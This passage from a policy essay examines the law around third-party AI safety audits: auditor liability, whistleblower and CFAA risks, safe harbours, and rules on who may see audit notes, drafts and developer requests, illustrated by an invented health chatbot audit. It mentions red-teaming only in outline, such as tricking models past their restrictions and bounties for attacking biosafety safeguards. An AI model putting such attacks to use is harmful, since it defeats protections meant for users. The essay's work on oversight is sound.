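The immunity may not stop a lawsuit early either. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. The federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because he did not yet have the facts to decide whether the immunity applied. An auditor might therefore win in the end but still have to pay for a defence.

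### Lawsuits, bans and lost invitations

The most direct risk for an invited auditor is a lawsuit for breach of contract. Its confidentiality agreement may define secret information very broadly, and the developer could seek damages or a court order forbidding further disclosure. US courts sometimes refuse to enforce a contract that would stop someone from reporting wrongdoing to the authorities, but they weigh the competing interests case by case, so an auditor cannot know the outcome beforehand.

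The law more clearly protects reports that concern investors' interests. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede an individual from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule is not limited to employees, and the SEC has used it against a privately held company. It would help a researcher working for an auditor who believed that a developer had misled investors about a model's safety, but not one worried only about the safety problem.

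An auditor can avoid much of this uncertainty by negotiating a clause that lets it report serious dangers to named authorities. The agreements that developers and auditors have described publicly mostly concern publication, so it is hard to know how common such clauses are.

Uninvited testers risk liability under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which penalises people who access a computer without authorisation and allows companies to bring civil claims. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the law narrowly, ruling that a police officer had not violated it when he searched a database he was allowed to use, even though he did so for an improper reason. A tester who merely breaks a chatbot's terms of service is therefore unlikely to violate the Act. A tester who continues after the company bans him is at greater risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016),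 the Ninth Circuit held that a firm had acted without authorisation when it evaded Facebook's technical blocks after receiving a letter telling it to stop.

The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research. The policy does not bind companies, and because it concerns security flaws, it may not cover a test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the ban on bypassing software locks, reasoning that researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' terms of service rather than from the ban.

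Companies have sued critics for research of this kind. After the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported on hate speech on X, X sued it for breach of contract, among other claims, over how the centre had collected the data. In 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the case, finding that X wanted to punish the centre for its speech, and X appealed. The ruling is encouraging for researchers, but it took eight months and the centre had to pay lawyers during that time.

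Banning a tester costs a company less than suing one. A tester whose account is closed can no longer check whether the flaw has been fixed, and usually has nobody to appeal to. A developer can similarly shut out an invited auditor by not inviting it back. US law generally lets a private company choose whom it works with, so the auditor would have little chance of forcing the developer to restore its access. Whistleblower laws do not help much either, because they mainly address the loss of something a person already has, such as a job or a contract.

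### Safe harbours since 2024

Researchers have tried to persuade companies to give up some of these powers voluntarily. In July 2023 several large AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems in their systems. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith testing. The paper behind it asked companies to commit not to sue testers who followed reasonable rules or suspend their accounts.

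*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), examined what had happened to the 2023 promise and found that none of the seven leading developers it reviewed offered comprehensive protection. Some paid people who found security flaws, but their terms of service often prohibited the tests needed to find safety flaws, such as tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. Security researchers working on ordinary software, by contrast, could rely on established disclosure rules, company promises and the Justice Department's policy.

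In March 2025 a group of 34 authors published a more practical plan. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise its four parts:

- a standard form on which a tester records the system, the time, the flaw, how to reproduce it and how often it occurs
- legal wording in which a developer promises not to sue unless there is evidence that the tester broke its published rules
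- rewards for finding safety flaws as well as security flaws
- a central body that would pass each report to every company affected and, after a delay, to the public.

A central body that receives reports matters because the same attack often works on several companies' models. A tester who reports it to only one developer may leave the others exposed, and making it public could help people who want to use it to cause harm.

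No developer appears to have adopted the whole plan. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to the legal promise, but it protects only evaluators a company has given access. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid outsiders to attack particular safeguards, such as those meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI's 2025 programme on biological risks required participants to apply and to sign a confidentiality agreement. Programmes like these reward testers for helping the company and let the company control what the public learns.

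In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs rewards programmes for many businesses, published standard wording for a safe harbour covering AI research. Businesses can choose whether to adopt it. Those that do treat good-faith testing as authorised and promise not to take legal action over it.

A safe harbour adds less for an invited auditor than for an uninvited tester, because the auditor already has permission to use the systems. It would help if the safe harbour also covered reports to regulators and decisions about future access. Evaluators asked for protection from retaliation in their open letter of September 2026, and a safe harbour limited to lawsuits would not meet that request.

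### When people rely on a wrong audit

An auditor can also be sued for missing a danger. Suppose an auditor reports that a developer's safeguards work, an insurer relies on the report to set its premium, and the safeguards fail. The developer could sue the auditor for breach of contract or professional negligence. The insurer has no contract with the auditor, and US courts have been cautious about claims from parties without one for almost a century.

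In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven certified the accounts of a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Company, and gave the company 32 copies of the certificate. The firm knew that Stern would show them to lenders but did not know which lenders. Ultramares, a finance company, lent Stern money after seeing a copy. Stern was insolvent and had faked some of its accounts, and it went bankrupt in 1925.

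In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court ruled that Ultramares could not recover from the accountants for negligence. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that a careless slip would otherwise expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He left them liable for fraud, and said that an audit could be evidence of fraud if it was careless enough to show that they did not genuinely believe its conclusions. For negligence claims, New York still requires something close to a direct relationship. The auditor must know which party will rely on its work and for what purpose, and must have done something that shows it understood this.

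Many other states follow Section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1977. Under Section 552, someone who negligently supplies false information in the course of business is liable only to the people they intend to guide, or know that their client intends to guide, in a particular transaction or a similar one. If an AI auditor knew that a developer wanted the report to persuade insurers, an insurer that relied on it might be able to sue in these states even if the auditor had never heard of that company, but a member of the public who read the report online could not.

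California adopted this approach in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), a suit against accountants by investors who had relied on a favourable audit of Osborne Computer before it collapsed. The state's supreme court refused to make auditors liable for negligence to everyone who might foreseeably rely on them. It reasoned that the client controls much of the information in an audit, so unlimited liability would be out of proportion to the auditor's fault. It also reasoned that sophisticated investors can do their own research or negotiate their own protection. The first reason applies at least as well to AI auditors, who often see only what the developer gives them. The second is weaker for most people who use an AI model, since they can't investigate it.

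It is uncertain whether the Restatement's rule covers AI audits, because it applies to information that someone supplies in the course of business or in a transaction in which they have a financial interest. METR takes no payment, so it might argue that its reports are outside the rule, but a court could decide that publishing audits is METR's business even if nobody pays for them individually.

Under Section 552, someone with a "public duty" to give information is liable to the whole class of people the duty is meant to protect. If that rule applied to the audits Illinois will require, an auditor could be liable to far more people. A court might hesitate to apply it because the Illinois Act bars private lawsuits over its own violations and puts most of its duties on the developer. But the Act also preserves existing remedies, so a lawyer could reasonably argue that the rule applies.

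These limits concern financial losses. Courts have been more willing to allow claims when people are physically hurt. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California woman slipped while wearing new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. The court allowed her to sue the magazine's publisher for negligently endorsing the shoes, although she had bought them from a shop. An auditor that lets a developer advertise its approval of a chatbot could face a similar claim from an injured user who relied on that approval.

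The proposed FRONTIER Act would protect licensed auditors from most lawsuits over catastrophic risks. Other auditors can reduce their exposure by stating what they examined, who should rely on the report and what they could not see, as METR did when it warned that its transcripts were incomplete. An auditor accused of negligence would also want its working notes to show that it asked the right questions and took reasonable care, but in Illinois a developer's restrictions on note-taking could leave the auditor without them.

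## Which rules would suit each kind of record?

An auditor accused of carelessness will want its notes preserved, the developer will often want them hidden, and an injured person will want to read them. Other fields and recent proposals offer five models for handling this conflict, and each suits some parts of an audit file better than others.

### An invented audit

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot that answers health questions. Before release, it tests whether the chatbot refuses to recommend dangerous doses of medicine, and it invites an auditor to review the test. The audit leaves four records:

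- **The notes.** An engineer tells the auditor that her team tested only single questions, because the launch date left no time to test long conversations. The auditor writes this down and adds, "Did managers know? Check." It checks and finds no evidence that they did.
- **The draft.** The auditor writes that the test covered 200 questions and was "inadequate".
- **The request.** A product manager emails the auditor that the test covered 400 questions, which is true. He also asks it to replace "inadequate" with "limited".
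- **The final report.** The auditor gives the right number and calls the test "limited".

A year later, near the end of a long conversation, the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose to a user. He takes it, suffers permanent liver damage and sues the developer in a US court. The developer replies that it took reasonable care and cites the audit as evidence.

The table shows who could obtain each record.

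| Model | Notes | Request | Draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full privilege | Nobody outside the audit | Nobody outside the audit | Nobody outside the audit | Anyone the developer shows it to |
| Expert-witness rule | The user | The user, because a manager sent it and not a lawyer | Normally nobody | The user |
| Financial-audit rule | The regulator, and the user by subpoena | The same | The same, if the auditor had to keep it | The regulator in full; the public sees the opinion |
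| Protected analysis, open facts | The user gets the engineer's account but not the question about managers | The user gets the correction; the rest depends on the version | The user gets the facts in it | Everyone, but the user cannot rely on its conclusions in court |
| Publication by default | Everyone, after redactions | Everyone, after redactions | Everyone, after redactions | Everyone, after redactions |

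Under all five models, the user could still question the engineer under oath and demand the developer's own test results. The models differ in how much the user could learn from the audit itself.

### Full privilege

A full privilege would let the developer refuse to hand over the notes, the request or the draft, much as a client can refuse to hand over a lawyer's advice. ABA Journal's *Beyond the Hype* gives the best argument for it: companies need protection to find out what has gone wrong, or could, without fear that the answer will harm them. It adds that companies often lose privilege by accident by delegating sensitive technical work to non-lawyers. With a privilege, the engineer might have told the auditor more about the launch date, and the auditor could have pursued its question about managers in writing.

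But that argument is about a company's own fact-finding. A developer that wants confidential legal advice about a model can already hire testers through its lawyers. It hires an independent auditor so that other people will believe the result. In the invented case, the developer would show the jury the word "limited" and withhold the email that asked for it. A legislature could prevent this by ending the privilege whenever a developer relies on the audit. However, the privilege would still belong to the developer, which could use it to stop an auditor from publishing, just as a client can normally stop a lawyer from revealing advice.

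Mondaq's *AI Audit Best Practices for Building User and Global Trust* describes industry leaders and regulators grappling with whether attorney-client privilege covers AI audits, and discusses a 2025 article on the same subject in *RAIL: The Journal of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & Law*. The law professor Ira Robbins offers a useful test for any new privilege, although he was writing about people who confide in chatbots. EDRM's *Against an AI Privilege* (2026) quotes his view that recognised privileges share four elements: a trusting human relationship, an enforceable duty of confidentiality, communications made for the protected purpose, and a public interest that outweighs the lost evidence.

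AI auditors do poorly on this test. A good auditor doubts what the developer tells it, so the relationship is not one of trust in Robbins's sense. The auditor usually has a duty of confidentiality, but it comes from a contract and has exceptions for what the auditor will publish. The developer talks to the auditor partly so that the auditor can tell others what it found. On the fourth element, there is still little evidence that a privilege would improve audits, and the Supreme Court has said that privileges should not be "lightly created".

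The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, considers the problem from the perspective of the people AI might harm. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) refers to eight factors that outside assessment will need to be effective, which are set out in a companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. The article warns that a badly designed system could ignore the most serious risks or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A full privilege would clearly protect companies more than people, because the user would lose evidence and get nothing in return.

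### The expert-witness rule

A law modelled on Rule 26(b)(4) would let an auditor withhold drafts and messages, but not notes, from the developer's lawyers. The auditor could then try out harsh wording in a draft without having to defend it in court. The best argument for such a law is that US courts have used the rule since 2010 in disputes where each side had a strong incentive to attack the other's expert.

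In the invented case, though, the rule would protect the draft but not the manager's email asking the auditor to remove "inadequate", so the user could still learn the draft's most important word. If the manager had asked a company lawyer to send the email, the user would see neither document.

It would also protect the wrong part of the notes. The user could read "Did managers know?" to a jury, even though the auditor had found nothing to support the suspicion. An expert can explain such a note during cross-examination, but an auditor who isn't part of the lawsuit may never get the chance.

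### The financial-audit rule

Under the financial auditing model, the auditor keeps a full file, a regulator can read all of it, and the public sees the auditor's opinion. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* calls financial auditing perhaps the closest analogy to AI assurance, because accountants have shared standards, certification, codes of conduct and clear liability. Fathom has a stake in that comparison, since it was behind California's law on independent verification organisations.

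The best argument for the model is that it lets a regulator act before anyone is hurt, while rules about lawsuits only help afterward. A regulator could have read the notes a month after the audit, seen that nobody had tested long conversations, and asked the developer to test them before the user was injured.

The user could also subpoena the file, as investors can subpoena an accountant's working papers. The file would probably include the draft, because the accountants' retention rules would arguably require the auditor to keep a draft that said "inadequate" when the report said "limited". A legislature could let only the regulator see the file, but that would create something close to a full privilege against injured people.

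Keeping a complete file does not make an auditor willing to report findings the developer dislikes. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and they cite research showing that such incentives bias financial audits towards what managers want. An auditor who depends on the developer's fees might have written "limited" in the first draft, so the file would contain no request to change the wording.

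The model would also require a clearer separation between auditing and advice than some AI proposals assume. Farley and Lansang imagine an auditor who finds that an insurer's pricing model relies on outdated data, introduces new controls, and monitors compliance in later audits. But Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that a firm deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it reviews. Her company sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in strict standards. If one firm both audits and advises a client, its file will mix advice to the client with evidence about it, and a regulator will struggle to decide which rules apply.

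### Protected analysis, open facts

Aviation and hospital law both separate facts from the conclusions people draw from them. A similar rule for AI audits would give the user the number of questions, the test results and the engineer's explanation of why the team skipped long conversations, but withhold the auditor's question about managers. The best argument for such a rule is that the injured person gets the evidence about what happened while the auditor remains free to speculate.

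*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, an online post from someone at Redwood Research, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. One auditor could run the tests and another interpret them, which would leave two files that the law could treat differently.

Most auditors, however, record facts and opinions in the same notebook, so a judge would have to sort them line by line. "We tested only single questions" is a fact. "We had no time" is partly an engineer's opinion about her managers' priorities, but it is also the sentence the user needs most. The manager's request to soften the report is an even harder case. A rule copied from aviation would make it public, while one copied from hospitals would keep it hidden.

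Developers may also dislike the aviation version because it would keep the auditor's conclusions out of court, so a developer could not tell a jury that an auditor had found its testing acceptable. By contrast, California's new law treats an approved auditor's work as relevant evidence.

### Publication by default

Under this model, the auditor would publish the whole file except for passages that it or the developer could justify removing, so nobody would have to trust the auditor's summary. A rival auditor, a doctor or a journalist might have noticed the missing test before the user relied on the chatbot, and other developers could have learned from the mistake.

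This would strongly discourage candour. An engineer who knows that strangers will read her explanation has more to lose by being frank than one who worries about a possible subpoena. Some test records would also show people how to get dangerous answers from the chatbot. The European think tank interface argues that outside evaluation will be more robust if companies know that commercially sensitive details will stay protected. If keeping any note secret required a public justification, developers would have a strong reason to refuse voluntary audits, and auditors would have a reason to write less.

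A weaker version would require a company to disclose only whether an audit took place. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, collected views on AI accountability from companies and campaigners. According to its *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations*, the accounting firm PwC recommended that companies be required to disclose any third-party assurance or state that nobody had done any accountability work. PwC sells assurance, but the proposal is still a simple way to show customers which developers have avoided outside scrutiny. It would do little to help the injured user, who already knows that the audit happened.

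### Why a developer might refuse an audit

The figures in this example are invented. A developer expects a voluntary audit to bring it $6 million in benefits, such as cheaper insurance and new customers. It puts the chance of a lawsuit at 5% and thinks exposed notes would add $200 million to what it would have to pay.

Expected cost of exposure = 0.05 × $200 million = $10 million

Net gain from the audit = $6 million − $10 million = −$4 million

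A developer that cares only about money declines the audit. It would accept if the chance of a lawsuit were below 3%, or if exposure added less than $120 million, so small changes in the assumptions can change its decision.

| Assumption | Expected cost of exposure | Net gain from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $10 million | −$4 million |
| The audit leads to repairs that cut the chance of a lawsuit to 2% | $4 million | $2 million |
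| The court opens only the facts, which add $80 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| Full privilege | $0 | $6 million |

Repairs are the reason to have a safety audit, so a calculation that ignores them undervalues audits. Even the second row understates the benefit, since it leaves out the other costs of the lawsuits that the repairs prevent. But a developer may not believe that an audit will find anything it can repair.

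Full privilege looks best in the table, which includes only the developer's gains and losses. If the notes would have helped injured people prove valid claims, those people lose the $10 million that the developer saves. Lawmakers might accept this if the privilege led to many more audits and fewer injuries, but they would need evidence of that, and the evidence from hospitals is weak.

### What a mandate can and cannot secure

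A legal requirement is the obvious answer to a developer that declines. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in a comment quoted in NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* that voluntary measures are not enough because audits must affect what developers care about most, including profit.

Breaking the requirement has to cost more than obeying it. With the invented figures, a developer in Illinois would lose $4 million by having the audit and at most $1 million, the fine for a first violation, by skipping it, so the fine alone would not be enough. A real company would also have to consider a public lawsuit by the state's Attorney General and the reaction of its customers, which could cost far more than the fine.

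Even under an effective mandate, the developer would still control what its staff say. The $10 million cost depends on the notes containing something harmful. The developer in the invented case could tell its engineers to answer only written questions, have a lawyer approve each answer, and say that the test covered "a range of questions". The auditor would finish the audit on time, and its notes would not mention long conversations. In Illinois, the developer could also restrict the notes.

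The EU's compulsory platform audits show the same limit. The mandate ensured that the audits took place, but auditors withheld some conclusions on the most contentious duties.

A privilege might help if employees stay quiet because they fear plaintiffs, but the most specific recent account describes fear of the employer. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees and said they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this and said close collaboration with independent safety organisations remained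 a core part of its work.

Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right. But if Balesni has described his former colleagues accurately, they fear their employer, and no rule about subpoenas would reassure them. Engineers in that position would benefit more from a law that forbids employers to punish them for answering auditors truthfully, but California's SB 53 does not include such a ban.

### The developer's requests and the auditor's doubts

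In the invented file, the auditor's "Did managers know? Check." and the manager's request to replace "inadequate" with "limited" would both embarrass the developer in court. There are good reasons to protect the auditor's words more than the manager's.

The auditor's question was a step towards a conclusion, and the auditor dropped it for lack of evidence. A jury could read more into the question than the auditor believed. Notes on AI tests are especially likely to contain such guesses. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is "very difficult" to be sure test results mean much beyond the settings tested. If courts routinely ordered the disclosure of such notes, careful auditors would stop writing down their doubts, and their audits would get worse. The user would lose little if the notes stayed private, because he can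 ask the managers under oath what they knew.

The manager was trying to change what other people would read, on behalf of a company with an interest in the wording. The user has few other ways to learn about the request. If the risk of exposure discouraged such requests, readers would often benefit. Secrecy makes it easier to pressure assessors to soften their conclusions, and Desai writes that oversight depends on assessors being able to report their concerns without that pressure.

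But the same email corrected a real mistake. Auditors need corrections, as METR did at OpenAI in August. A plaintiff's lawyer could make an innocent edit look sinister, and a developer that feared this might stop commenting and leave errors uncorrected.

Companies would probably still send most corrections, because a correction usually helps the company that makes it. The manager would want the figure of 400 on record no matter who read his email. Aircraft manufacturers submit proposed findings about a crash to a public file even though they expect lawsuits over it.

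Corrections that hurt the developer are a harder case. If the engineer noticed that her team had run the test on an older version of the chatbot and told the auditor, she would improve the report but weaken her employer's defence. The user could learn which version the team tested from the developer's own records, so protecting her email might only delay when he finds out, although delay can be worth a lot to a defendant who hopes to settle.

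A request about tone can also be right. Testing a chatbot on four hundred single questions does show something about how it answers them, so "inadequate" may have been too harsh. With disclosure, the manager could still make that argument, and a judge or regulator could assess it. The choice of adjective would also matter less if the auditor had to describe the test's limits exactly. "The developer tested only single questions" would have warned readers more effectively than either adjective. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings state their assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

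Brundage and colleagues also want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors, with safeguards against undue influence on the conclusions. A comment log would be a practical way to do this. For each comment, the auditor would record:

1. who made it and when
2. the passage before and after any change
3. the evidence the developer offered
4. why the auditor accepted or rejected it.

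The log would have to include spoken requests, or the developer would make the most sensitive ones by phone. It should also include requests from the developer's lawyers, because a lawyer who asks an independent auditor to change a sentence is not giving legal advice to a client.

### Combining the models

No single model handles all four records in the invented audit well, but a legislature could combine the models. The table shows one combination that follows from the arguments above.

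| Record | Courts | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test logs | Open, with a protective order for secrets | Open | Main results |
| Interview notes | Open on what happened | Open | Closed |
| Auditor's tentative analysis | Closed, unless a judge finds a strong need | Open | Closed |
| Developer's comments | Open, through the log | Open | A statement of any changes to conclusions |
| Drafts | Closed, if the log is complete | Open | Closed |
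| Final report | Open | Unredacted | Redacted, with reasons |

The judge's power over tentative analysis matters because an auditor may drop a doubt for a bad reason. If the log showed that the auditor dropped the question about managers the day after the developer complained about it, the judge could read the notes in private and decide whether the user should have them. If the auditor dropped it only because they found no evidence, the question would stay closed.

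Giving the regulator almost everything is the most valuable part of the combination, and it depends on the regulator having staff who can understand the files. The regulator's copies would need a privilege like the one that covers the PCAOB's inspection files. Otherwise a plaintiff could go to the regulator for analysis that a court had refused to release.

Even with this combination, some developers would decline a voluntary audit, because the injured user would still get the engineer's account and the manager's request, which are probably the most damaging records in the file. Lawmakers who want the user to have this evidence would probably also need to mandate audits, with larger penalties than Illinois has set.

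### What a contract can change, and what needs a law

A developer and an auditor could adopt much of this without waiting for a legislature. Their contract could:

- allow the auditor to keep any notes that support its conclusions
- require a comment log and say who may read it
- let the auditor publish a list of what it asked for and did not get
- permit the auditor to report serious dangers to named authorities
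- promise not to punish employees who answer the auditor's questions
- give a regulator the unredacted report.

The auditor needs bargaining power to get these terms. NPR reports that without uniform rules, evaluators face a "lopsided power dynamic" with the companies they assess. The Redwood writer says that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten the organisation's existence, whereas an auditor that depends on developers' fees is less free to walk away. Brundage and colleagues suggest standardised terms of engagement, so that a developer cannot shop for a more accommodating auditor. The White House Accord does not supply such terms. Desai notes that it does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

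Only legislation can bind people outside the contract or a developer that refuses to sign. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an online post about New York's law, argues that confidentiality agreements between developers and assessors should not keep findings from regulators. A contract can allow a regulator to see the findings, but only a law can guarantee that access without the developer's consent. A duty to keep notes, penalties for pressuring an auditor and reliable protection for employees who speak to one also need a law if they are to apply without that consent.

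New public bodies would also need legislation or some other source of public authority. According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, the AI researcher Deborah Raji has suggested a national system for reporting AI incidents, which would help set priorities for audits, and an oversight board that would certify auditors and set their standards.

A developer's promise not to sue auditors does not stop anyone else from suing them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want policymakers as well as developers to create safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing. They would protect only auditors who follow established best practices, and they want to avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody is responsible for a harm. If the hypothetical auditor had immunity and the developer could blame the auditor for missing the fault, the injured user might receive no compensation.

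A privilege also needs a law, and which legislature should pass it depends on the lawsuit. A state privilege for an auditor's tentative analysis would normally apply to the user's injury claim, but not if investors sued the same developer under federal securities law. Only Congress could reliably extend the privilege to that suit. The committees that write federal court rules could propose protecting auditors' drafts, as they did for experts' drafts in 2010, but a new rule that creates an evidentiary privilege has no effect unless Congress approves it by statute.
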